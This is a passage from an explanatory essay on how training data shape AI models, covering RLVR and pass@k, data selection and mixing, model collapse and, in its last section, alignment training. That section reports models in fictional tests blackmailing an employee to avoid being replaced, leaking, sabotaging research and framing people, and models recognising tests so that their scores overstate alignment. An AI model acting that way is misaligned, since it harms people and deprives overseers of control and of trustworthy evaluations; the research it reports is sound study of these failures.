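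The crossover still appears in newer experiments. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RLVR raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), ordinary GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it couldn't. A small net change can therefore hide larger changes in both directions. Some of these losses and gains may be due to chance, because a model with a 1-in-256 probability of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in only about 63% of batches of 256 attempts.

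*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examined problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during training. The same caution applies, since the untrained model would probably have solved a few of them if tested again. In a more convincing experiment, training only on the questions with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks. Training on easier questions could lower it.

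The loss of variety comes from how often each method is reinforced. Suppose a model can solve a question by a common method, which succeeds in 9% of all its answers, or by a rare one, which succeeds in 1%. A group of eight answers contains a success by the common method 53% of the time and one by the rare method 8% of the time. The algorithm therefore reinforces the common method far more often, and nothing in the reward preserves the rare one. If a different question can be solved only by the rare method, the model may lose its ability to answer it. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise concludes that crossovers show how training moves probability between questions, rather than a fixed limit on what the base model can become.

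In principle there is no such limit, because a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, however small. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain a right answer. The practical question is whether training can make a model regularly give an answer that was previously too rare to find with any feasible amount of sampling.

Studies of the models' internals give mixed evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that apparently emerged during training. Some respond to phrases such as the one that introduces a final answer, so they may reflect style more than ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed the model's output distribution but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

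### Practising combinations

School and competition mathematics is poorly suited to testing for new abilities, because pretraining text is full of it. Some replies to Yue and colleagues used artificial tasks instead. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and a different Yue, 2025) describes two of these replies. ProRL, by Liu and colleagues, improved performance on reasoning tasks that base models did badly. Yuan and colleagues trained models to apply one invented function to the result of another, and the models could then handle new combinations that the base model had failed on.

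*Select and Improve* (2026) got a less encouraging result with chains of arithmetic problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. When fine-tuning included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five. When fine-tuning included only single problems, reinforcement learning didn't help, although the model could solve each problem on its own. Perhaps almost every attempt at a chain failed, leaving almost no successes to reinforce.

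*OMEGA* (2025) also found that models often can't combine skills they practised separately. After reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills, models often scored over 69% on each but usually failed on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

Direct practice at combining works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems, so that the answer to one became part of the next, and tested models on chains of three:

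| Model size (parameters) | Trained on the original problems | Trained on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Practice on combinations of skills also improves the separate skills, according to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), but practice on separate skills may not be enough for the model to handle combinations. The transfer rate $t$ therefore depends on the direction of transfer. A developer who can use only one kind of practice should probably choose combinations, as long as the model sometimes gets them right.

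Even then, transfer is uneven. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. The models learned to combine more numbers than they had practised with and to handle expressions with unfamiliar structures, but they remained unreliable on expressions that nest to the right, such as $a-(b-(c-d))$.

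### Varying what pretraining contained

Whether an ability is new is hard to tell when nobody knows what the base model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models (100 million parameters) entirely on artificial arithmetic stories. They controlled how many operations each problem needed and what the story was about, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

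In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on these problems but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve in 128 attempts, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. These gains disappeared when the practice problems were too easy or too hard.

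The second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used a rare kind of story. Those rare examples all had only two operations. Reinforcement learning then used 200,000 problems, half of them with the rare kind of story and some needing up to 20 operations. When the rare kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model didn't learn to handle it. At 1%, it learned to solve even the longest problems, and pass@128 rose by as much as 60 points.

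This is good evidence for covering rare cases before reinforcement learning begins, but it also shows that the examples can be simple. Two-operation problems were enough because the model had already learned longer calculations from the common stories. Zhang and colleagues call 1% sparse, but that is about 100 million tokens if the share is measured in tokens. Larger models might manage with a smaller share, since they learned rarer tasks in the OLMo experiments.

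Zhang and colleagues also split a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and ordinary training on problems of intermediate difficulty. The combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. A larger share of ordinary training worked better for problems just beyond the original range, while a larger share of reinforcement learning worked better for the hardest ones.

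Song and colleagues found that a model's score before reinforcement learning can be a poor predictor of its final score. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on general text, then trained them on worked solutions to puzzles, and finally used reinforcement learning on new combinations of the same operations. For other models, they mixed the worked solutions into the later part of pretraining, and in some cases used them again during reinforcement learning. On puzzles of familiar size, the model trained on the solutions in a separate stage scored higher before reinforcement learning, but the best of the other models scored higher afterwards.

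### Training for one verifier at another's expense

Training for one task can also remove answers that a later task needs. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) used one verifier that checked final answers in mathematics and another that checked whether responses followed instructions, such as those about length and format. They trained two models with each verifier and measured how well the models did on the task they had not been trained on.

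Mathematics training raised one model's pass@1 on an instruction-following test by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 responses satisfied every instruction fell by 9.8 points. The model succeeded every time or failed every time on more prompts than before.

Training on instructions lowered the model's success at mathematics for every number of attempts from 4 to 32. When Wei and colleagues then trained the model on mathematics, the share of questions it got right only some of the time fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. This was partly progress, because the model now got 47.7% of questions right every time, but it got another 50.8% wrong every time and could learn nothing from them.

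The models had apparently lost little mathematical ability. Most of the change was in the first few words of their responses. After training on instructions, they tended to start with an answer instead of working step by step. Wei and colleagues found that controlling the opening words affected how easily the models reached correct answers. For one model, the most likely first token after training had an average probability of only 0.4% beforehand. Reweighting can therefore change behaviour a great deal without adding any ability.

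Wei and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. They also tried penalising the model for moving too far from its earlier state. The strongest penalty they tested preserved most of the model's mathematical ability but gave the smallest gains in following instructions.

### The first success

A model that never succeeds at a task can learn from worked examples. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) put worked examples into half of the prompts at the start of training and gradually reduced the share to zero. They tried this with Q, a programming language for finance that is rare in public code. Their model had already trained on text about Q but solved none of the test problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its score to 5.0%, and the version with examples raised it to 26.3%, with no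 examples in the test prompts. In a separate test on five kinds of puzzle, the method improved results on all five with GRPO but worsened results on two with another algorithm.

Cai and colleagues gave five models 256 attempts at each of many mathematics problems. For each model, they then picked 10 problems it had solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 it hadn't solved at all, and had a stronger model write solutions. They trained each model on these solutions before applying reinforcement learning on problems chosen to suit its level. After three such rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. About 20 solutions a round can't cover many kinds of problem, so much of the gain must have come from transfer, the choice of practice problems, or both.

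A program that plays against copies of itself automatically gets suitable practice. Nearly every game of Go has a winner, so there is almost always something to reinforce, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. Programs trained this way have found strategies that no human had shown them. But they explore only the situations that arise in these games, as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones suggests.

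For other tasks, a developer has to arrange the sequence. Suppose a problem needs four unfamiliar steps, and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts, so a group of 64 attempts almost never contains a success. Now suppose the model first practises problems that need only one of the steps, and reinforcement learning raises its success on that step to 90%. It then solves 9% of problems that add a second step. If each stage works equally well, its success rate starts at 8.1% when the third step is added and 7.3% when the fourth is added, so a group of 64 attempts almost always contains a success. After all four stages, the model solves the original problem about 66% of the time.

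This kind of practice is real exploration, because it reaches answers that direct sampling almost never would. Practising only problems that the model already solves fairly often mostly reweights its existing answers, and can make it lose some of the rare ones. The sequence also depends on the model having a reasonable chance of producing each step at the start. If its chance of producing one of the four steps is one in a billion, easier problems that include that step won't help, and the model needs an example of it from another source.

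## How should a training set be chosen?

When a model can't get the examples it needs from its own practice, a developer has to find them elsewhere, usually among far more material than one training run can use. One public web crawl contains 24 trillion tokens, much of it duplicated, garbled or irrelevant. That is too much for people to read, so a program has to choose the examples, and matching a distribution requires a different program from covering it.

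### Text that resembles a target

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, turned the density ratio into a working tool called DSIR. The developer supplies some target text, such as biology papers. DSIR estimates how likely each document is under the target and under the raw collection, then draws documents with chances proportional to the ratio. Estimating the probability of a whole document directly is hopeless, so DSIR counts words and pairs of neighbouring words and treats each as an independent draw. The weight of a document $x$ is then

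$$w(x)=\prod_j\left(\frac{q_j}{p_j}\right)^{z_j},$$

where $z_j$ is how often word or pair $j$ occurs in the document, $q_j$ is its share of the target text and $p_j$ its share of the raw collection.

Suppose "gene" is three times as common in the target as in the raw collection, "game" is a third as common, and everything else is equally common in both:

| Document | Words that matter | Weight | Chance of being drawn first |
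|---|---|---|---|
| A | "gene" once | 3 | 69% |
| B | Neither | 1 | 23% |
| C | "game" once | 1/3 | 8% |

If the developer keeps two of the three documents, document C still has a 27% chance of being kept. A filter that kept only the highest-scoring documents would always drop it, and the selection would be less varied than the target.

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues used DSIR to choose extra training text for RoBERTa, an older language model, before tuning it on eight classification tasks. Scores averaged 83.8, compared with 82.6 for randomly chosen text and 83.5 for text from sources that experts had picked. The choice of target made a larger difference. Using the worst of the eight selections for each task lowered scores by 6% on average and by up to 30%.

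DSIR did less well in a recent rerun by Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026). *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* describes models trained from scratch on 70 billion tokens, selected to resemble seven question-answering tests. When models with 3.33 billion parameters were trained on text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, DSIR and random selection both scored 62.8% on those tests. A newer filter, which keeps the 20% of documents that bring the overall word frequencies closest to the target's, scored 64.6%. On four other tests, random selection scored 44.9%, DSIR 43.4% and the newer filter 45.6%. The researchers attribute much of DSIR's shortfall to a bias related to document length. DSIR multiplies the weights of the words in a document, so if each occurrence of "gene" triples the weight, ten occurrences give a weight of 59,049.

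The clearest picture of what matching buys and costs comes from *BETR*, a method described in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). It places test questions and web documents in a shared space where similar texts lie close together, and favours documents that are very close to at least one question. (The questions come from the tests' practice sets, not the ones used for scoring.) The models below had 7 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

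| How the training text was chosen | Average on 10 standard tests | Average on 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier general-purpose filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| To resemble the 10 tests | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| To resemble the 39 tests | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Matching did better on the tests it targeted and about two points worse on others. When it targeted 39 varied tests, it did at least as well as the earlier filter on both the target tests and the others. In smaller runs, targeting up to five tests brought little improvement on other tests. Performance then rose steadily as the target grew more varied, which suggests that matching starts to work like coverage when it has enough targets.

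Matching training data to a single target can leave a model weak on other tasks. After training on 140 billion tokens of text that resembled a test of everyday physical reasoning, a model scored 27% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects where guessing scores 25%. A model trained on text that resembled MMLU scored 53%.

### Thinning out the common cases

Coverage methods usually begin by removing near-duplicates. If a web page appears on 1,000 sites, random sampling counts it as 1,000 examples, although a model learns little from each copy after the first. *EndoDINO* (2025) started with 3.5 billion frames of video from inside the digestive tract. Keeping five of every 30 frames left about 580 million, and removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 112 million.

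The next step is to balance the remaining pictures. A program computes a numerical summary of each picture, groups similar pictures into clusters, and draws about equally from each cluster. Duplicates have to be removed first, because otherwise a cluster of near-identical frames could get as large a share as a varied one.

One round of clustering isn't enough to balance a collection, because the usual method creates more clusters where there are more data. Suppose a collection has 90,000 photographs of cows on grass and 1,000 of cows on beaches, and the program makes 45 clusters from the first and five from the second. Drawing equally from all 50 raises the share of beach photographs from about 1% to 10%. If the program then clusters the 50 cluster centres, it might make six clusters of grass and two of beach, and drawing equally from those eight would raise the share to 25%. Each further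 round flattens the distribution more. *MarineSet* (2026) used four rounds to balance underwater sound recordings.

*DINOv3* (2025) compared this method with matching directly. Its developers had about 17 billion pictures from Instagram. For coverage, they used five layers of clusters to select 1.7 billion. For matching, they retrieved pictures similar to those in existing collections. In shortened training runs, the scores were:

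| Training pictures | ImageNet | ObjectNet | iNaturalist | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced across clusters | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Similar to chosen collections | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Both, plus existing collections | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Matching did better on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a test of telling species apart, while coverage did better on landmarks and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions and places. The combination did best on every test, but its ImageNet results are slightly inflated because a tenth of its training steps used only ImageNet's training pictures.

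Balancing can't create examples that the collection lacks. *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology* (Chen et al., 2025) found that selecting more than 1% of its microscope images exhausted the smallest clusters, so larger selections stayed clearly unbalanced. The method also selects as many images from a cluster of blurred or broken pictures as from any other, unless someone removes that cluster. Which pictures count as similar depends on the network that computes the summaries. If its summaries don't distinguish two rare diseases, both fall into one cluster and share the places given to it.

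### Mixing whole sources

Text collections often come in labelled parts, such as encyclopedias, computer code and scientific papers. The developer then only has to choose each part's share of the training set. One approach is to give more weight to the parts where a model's error is high, but some text is unpredictable, so a high error does not always mean that the model has more to learn.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, deal with this by measuring how far a model lags behind another model. They first train a small reference model on a default mixture. They then train a second small model and, after each step, multiply the weight $\alpha_i$ of each source by an amount that depends on its excess loss:

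$$\alpha_i\leftarrow\frac{\alpha_i\,e^{\lambda_i}}{\sum_k \alpha_k\,e^{\lambda_k}},\qquad \lambda_i=\text{loss of the second model}-\text{loss of the reference}.$$

Negative differences count as zero. Suppose the reference model has a loss of 4.9 on chat logs and 2.0 on legal text, while the second model has losses of 5.0 and 2.5. The excess loss is 0.1 on chat logs and 0.5 on legal text. If the two weights started equal, they would become 40% for chat logs and 60% for legal text, even though chat logs have the higher loss. The average weights over the whole run become the mixture for the large model.

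This procedure used models with 280 million parameters to choose a mixture of the 22 sources in the Pile, a public collection, for a model with 8 billion. The larger model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tests was 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture, and the model reached the default's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Its predictions improved on all 22 sources, even those with a smaller share than before, so training on some sources must have helped considerably with others.

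General web pages rose from 11% to 61% of the mixture, philosophy papers rose from 0.3% to 2.7%, and arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%, so the mixture did not simply favour rare sources. When the small models had a billion parameters instead, most of the increase went to a different collection of web pages. Several quite different mixtures may therefore work about equally well.

DoReMi's results are less impressive in later comparisons. *DataFlex* (2026) tested it on a model with 3 billion parameters and 6 billion training tokens, where it raised the MMLU score by 0.45 points over natural proportions, to 25.6%. That is barely above guessing, so the result is weak evidence either way. *TANDEM* (2026) reports that, on a model with 160 million parameters, a newer method did about as well as DoReMi and other methods when data were plentiful, and clearly better when data were scarce.

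Many developers now fit a curve instead. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the version behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models. They train dozens of tiny models on different mixtures, measure each on a set of tasks, and fit a formula that predicts every task's score from the mixture. A program then finds the mixture with the best predicted average. They recommend at least $3(m+1)$ tiny models for $m$ sources, or 75 for 24 sources. (*Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) saves some of this work by merging already trained models to imitate a mixture.)

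The best predicted mixture may call for more of a source than exists. If code makes up 5% of the available text and the mixture calls for 40%, a run as long as the whole collection would repeat each piece of code eight times. Chen, Murray and colleagues therefore cap a source's share at

$$\frac{kN_i}{R},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of tokens available from source $i$, $R$ is the length of the run and $k$ is the most repeats allowed. With $k=4$, code could have at most 20%.

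In a test on 64 sources, using models with a billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the method's mixture improved performance by about 12% over natural proportions and reached the same level with a third of the training. But the mixture with the best predicted score did worse in practice than one that stayed closer to natural proportions. The tiny models' results are noisy, and natural proportions are a reasonable guess when the evidence for a different mixture is weak.

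### Easy and hard examples

A developer also has to choose examples within each kind of case. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analysed which examples to discard when training a simple learner that separates two classes with a flat boundary in many dimensions. Easy examples are far from the boundary and hard ones are close to it.

Keeping only the hard examples worked best when there was plenty of data to start with, and keeping only the easy ones worked best when data were scarce. An easy example shows roughly which way the boundary between classes faces. A hard one fixes the boundary precisely near one point but gives little information about the rest of it, so a learner needs many hard examples to locate the whole boundary. The same pattern appeared in an image-recognition network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures.

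In their theory, pruning could bring huge gains. Random examples become less informative as a data set grows, and going from 3% to 2% error might take ten times as much data. With a perfect ranking of difficulty, and harsher pruning as the data set grows, a few well-chosen examples could achieve the same improvement. Real rankings are far from perfect, and most of the ten they tried scaled poorly to ImageNet. Mislabelled pictures also look hard, so a crude ranking will keep them.

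*BETR* found that keeping the top 3% of web text worked best in training runs that used $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, but estimated that 30% would be best for $10^{23}$ operations, slightly more than its largest run used. A filter that works well in a small experiment may therefore be too strict for a full-size model. These results don't directly test Sorscher and colleagues' finding, because *BETR* ranks text by relevance rather than difficulty.

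### Broad first, narrow last

Developers often combine breadth and fit by training in stages. They start with a wide mixture, which gives the model general skills, and finish with data that match the intended use. The broad stage raises the transfer rate $t$ for later training.

Toyota Research Institute tested broad training followed by narrow training on robots in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The broad stage used about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, mostly recorded while people controlled robots by hand. About 550 hours came from the institute's own 532 tasks and the rest from public data. The narrow stage used demonstrations of one task. For comparison, the institute trained the same kind of network from scratch on the same single-task demonstrations.

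The tests used a pair of robot arms at a table, and a simulator with similar scenes. Each policy was tested 50 times on each task on real robots, and usually 200 times in simulation. The people running the real robots didn't know which policy they were testing, and they matched the starting positions of objects to a reference image so that every policy started from the same scene. This is unusually careful for robotics, where a few videos of successful attempts often serve as evidence.

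For new tasks, the broadly trained policies needed three to five times fewer demonstrations to match those trained from scratch. In one real-world task, setting a breakfast table, the broadly trained policy got further with 15% of the demonstrations than the one trained from scratch did with all of them.

The two-stage policies' advantage grew when conditions changed. They were clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks in ordinary simulated scenes, and on 10 of 16 when the scenes had new lighting, textures, camera positions and sometimes extra objects. The narrow data didn't include these changes, so the robustness must have come from the broad stage.

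Without the narrow second stage, the broadly trained policy did about as well as the single-task policies in simulation and worse on real robots in ordinary conditions. The second stage did not always help, though. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fully trained policy succeeded in a third of attempts, and in 89 of 200 the robot never left its starting position. After the tests, the team found a coding error in the broad stage, but a smaller experiment suggested that fixing it would, if anything, help the broadly trained policies.

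Whether broad training is worthwhile depends on how many tasks share it. The institute's own part of the training data contained 64,262 demonstrations. If a new task needs 200 demonstrations from scratch but only 50 after broad training, each task saves 150, and the institute would make up for its own demonstrations after about 430 tasks. A company with one task would do better to record 200 demonstrations, unless it could get the broad model from someone else or needed the robustness.

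Kim, Chung and colleagues report a similar pattern in a language model with 30 billion parameters. After a broad first stage of training, the usual second stage used about 2 trillion tokens and raised the model's MMLU score from 71.2% to 75.6%. When they filtered the web text to resemble the target tests, a second stage of 200 billion tokens raised the score to 74.3%, 70% of the gain with a tenth of the data. On a harder version of MMLU, the two approaches did equally well.

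### Data made to order

If nobody has recorded a kind of case, the developer has to get someone or something to create examples. For office work, this usually means paying experts. *The data black hole at the center of AI* cites the websites of two suppliers, Mercor and Surge, which advertise for specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research. Many of the experts also write rubrics, which list the points a good answer should meet. A model can then grade new answers against the rubric, so developers can use reinforcement learning on tasks that no simple program can check. Patel says that the industry earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions.

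This market produces a kind of matching, because a company that buys the most valuable skills first ranks kinds of work by frequency times importance, much as the weights $q_ic_i$ do in the budget formula.

Patel also thinks that data explain why openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Anyone can collect a closed model's answers through its public service, but not its training methods. This is plausible, but published research and staff who change jobs could also explain the short lag.

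Practice tasks are much easier to generate with programs when a computer can check the answers. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) gave a language model about 100 keywords and had it write eight practice environments for each. An environment is a short program that generates problems, states them in words and checks answers. In one, the model has to find the route with the smallest total through a grid of numbers, from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. A 4-by-4 grid has 20 routes and a 7-by-7 grid has 924, but a few lines of code can find the best one immediately. A model can therefore write a checker that correctly grades answers to problems the model itself would get wrong.

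A language model then reviewed the environments and sent faulty ones back for revision. He, Weir and colleagues also removed any environment whose supposedly harder problems weren't harder in practice, often because the model solved all of them or none. That left 418 environments, from which they generated 16,000 problems, or about 38 each. After reinforcement learning on these, a model with 7 billion parameters improved on every test:

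| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.8% | 14.0% |

Some of the keywords came from showing a model one problem from each part of BIG-Bench Hard, so the result on that benchmark partly reflects distribution matching. The mathematics results are better evidence of transfer, since the environments weren't designed for those tests. Using more environments also helped when the total number of problems stayed the same, so for this sort of practice, 38 problems of each of 418 kinds are more useful than many problems of a few kinds.

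### When models learn from models

Data generated by a model can lose rare cases. Suppose a case makes up 0.1% of the real data, and a model matches the frequencies in its 1,000 training examples exactly. There is a 37% chance that those examples don't include the case. If the model then generates 1,000 examples to train its successor, and each successor does the same, the chance that the case is gone after ten generations is about 84%, because it can't return once it disappears. A case that starts out fifty times as common has almost no chance of disappearing in that time. Common settings for generating text speed up this loss by discarding unlikely words.

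In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to fine-tune the next one, and repeated this several times. Each generation predicted real text less well than the one before. When they kept a tenth of the original text in every generation, the predictions worsened much less.

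Replies have focused on the assumption that new data replace the old. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the earlier data and added each model's output to it, and the models stopped getting steadily worse. In a simple mathematical version, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data are replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value if they accumulate. Developers normally keep their old data, so complete collapse seems unlikely in practice. A milder loss is still possible, because the original examples of a rare case remain but make up a shrinking share of the growing collection.

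Rewriting real documents is less risky than generating text from nothing, because every rewrite starts from something a person wrote. Nemotron-CC, one of the two web collections in the *BETR* experiments, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are rewritten text. Without further filtering, models trained on it scored 64.9 on the ten standard tests, compared with 63.3 for the other collection. The two collections also removed duplicates differently, so the rewriting may not explain the higher score. Nemotron-CC includes rewrites of the best documents in five styles and of the worst in only one, which raises the share of good text but doesn't specifically protect rare subjects.

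### The case for staying narrow

Damien Henry, who co-founded the image-editing company ClipDrop, argues against breadth for its own sake in *Statistical distribution is all you need to understand about AIs* (2025). He says that a model covering a broader range of cases has to be larger, which makes it slower and more expensive, and that it may do worse at the one thing customers want.

The *BETR* experiments support him for models of a fixed size. Training data chosen for all ten standard tests together gave lower scores on nearly every test than data chosen for that test alone. The difference was 1.4 points on an easy science test, 4.1 on MMLU and 8.4 on a trivia test. The gap may shrink in larger models, because they can learn from rarer examples and did best with less strict filters in the same experiments.

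Henry's example shows the danger of a training set that is too narrow. ClipDrop's phone app removed the backgrounds from photographs. Its model had learned partly from users' pictures and worked well because people mostly photographed simple things, such as a mug or a hand. When the company put the same model on the web, people uploaded portraits with complicated hair and were disappointed with the results. The company retrained the model to handle such hair, and users were satisfied again.

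A bad cut-out is easy to notice and does no harm, so ClipDrop could match its training data to one group of users and wait for complaints from the next group before expanding it. Before a robot that handles knives is deployed, its training data needs to cover some of the variety that later users will bring.

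## Does practising difficult decisions make an AI system's conduct reliable?

If a model might blackmail someone or switch off its own monitoring, the company that makes it can't wait for complaints, as ClipDrop did. Developers try to prevent such conduct through alignment training, but the most serious decisions are rare, so ordinary use supplies few examples, and a model can't practise them in real situations. Developers can simulate them, but a model that knows it is in a simulation may learn only how to behave in simulations, whereas a pilot who knows she is in a simulator still learns how to save a real aircraft.

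Mistakes of skill also tend to be easier to detect than faults of conduct. If a model wrongly learns in training that logarithms nearly always begin with the digit 2, its design for a bridge will fail some check, and the model can trace the error. But if it learns a tendency to make people depend on it, no calculation will come out wrong and prompt it to look for the fault.

The best-known test of conduct comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave various companies' models a harmless business goal and an email account at a fictional firm. The firm then either planned to replace the model or took a direction that conflicted with the model's goal. In one scenario, the emails show that the employee about to wipe the model is having an affair. At least some models from every developer resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar misconduct.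 According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time.

### Broader practice

A researcher who spent two decades on neural-network models of the brain proposes broadening alignment training to cover more types of decision and more varied contexts. Models would practise deciding whether to evade human control, what to do with a chance to seize power, and how to think about their own goals. The scenarios would vary widely in length, setting and detail so that the model learned to ignore these features, much as training with random colours taught a network to ignore the look of a simulated table. Most training would still concern everyday tasks, so the proposal might require little extra training.

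Training models to reason about their goals could be dangerous, according to the proposal. If most of a model's training rewards ruthlessly pursuing power, and a little at the end teaches it to conclude that it is a harmless assistant, a model that reasons well might later decide that the conclusion was false. It is also unclear which dimensions to broaden, because nobody has a good way to measure how far apart two passages of text are.

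Critics replied that Anthropic had already tried something very similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and had produced a model better at recognising tests. The proposal's author agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired, but suspected that the scenarios were too few and too similar in form.

### What Sonnet 4.5 learned

Anthropic's own account supports part of the objection. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) confirms that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and that its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, citing the system card that Anthropic published with the model, reports that Sonnet 4.5 also recognised many of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model for deception, could not rule out that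 this recognition explained some of the model's good results (Fortune, 2025).

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic's researchers then found internal features that became active when the model read the blackmail emails and seemed to represent the scenario as artificial. These features had grown stronger during training, and suppressing them made misconduct more common in some tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports a misconduct rate of 0% normally and about 8% when this recognition was partly suppressed.

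A test score can therefore improve without any change in conduct. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises a share $r$ of the tests, the measured rate of misconduct is

$$m(1-r).$$

If $m=8\%$, the measured rate is 4% for a model that recognises half the tests and 0.4% for one that recognises 95% of them, even though both would behave equally badly in real use.

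Sonnet 4.5 probably improved, though by less than its scores suggest. According to Transformer, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models even when its recognition of tests was suppressed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, also points out that it did better in tests it had no way to recognise as tests.

It is less clear that practice on test-like dilemmas caused models to recognise tests. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with the same kind of practice, remarked so often that it was being tested that Anthropic chose not to publish its full results on such dilemmas. Anthropic explains in the model's system card, quoted by the software developer Willison, that it didn't trust the results to represent real extreme situations. But Kutasov and colleagues say that Haiku 4.5 and the larger model are the only two released models that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas,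 and recognition kept growing afterwards. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, from 2026, mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal states largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest. More capable models may be better at noticing implausible stories, in which case leaving such stories out of training will not keep them from recognising tests.

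### Practice at giving advice

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail and what training would prevent it. They mostly worked with Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 and their base models. Anthropic had pretrained both models before it published the blackmail test, so their pretraining data could not have included accounts of it. The researchers measured how often each version of a model misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They also ran an automated audit for a wider range of misconduct.

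The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas similar in structure to the test, then kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had declined to misbehave. Training on these lowered Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right decision in a very similar case.

The examples worked better when they included good reasons. The researchers added instructions telling the model to be open, respect rules and leave final decisions to people. They collected its answers, then removed the instructions before training. These answers contained much more reasoning about ethics, and training on them lowered the rate to 3%.

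In another training set, a person faces the dilemma instead of the model. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. The model discusses the risks but declines to choose the threshold, because the people responsible for the grid should decide. The model has no tools in these conversations, and nobody threatens to shut it down.

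| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Average misconduct in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the right decision | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with ethical reasoning too | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The audit distinguished between the last two rows. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misconduct. Advice was also about 28 times as efficient on the three dilemmas. If transfer alone explained this, each token of advice would have the same effect as about 28 tokens of practice on the kind of case in the test, so the transfer rate $t$ would be far above 1.

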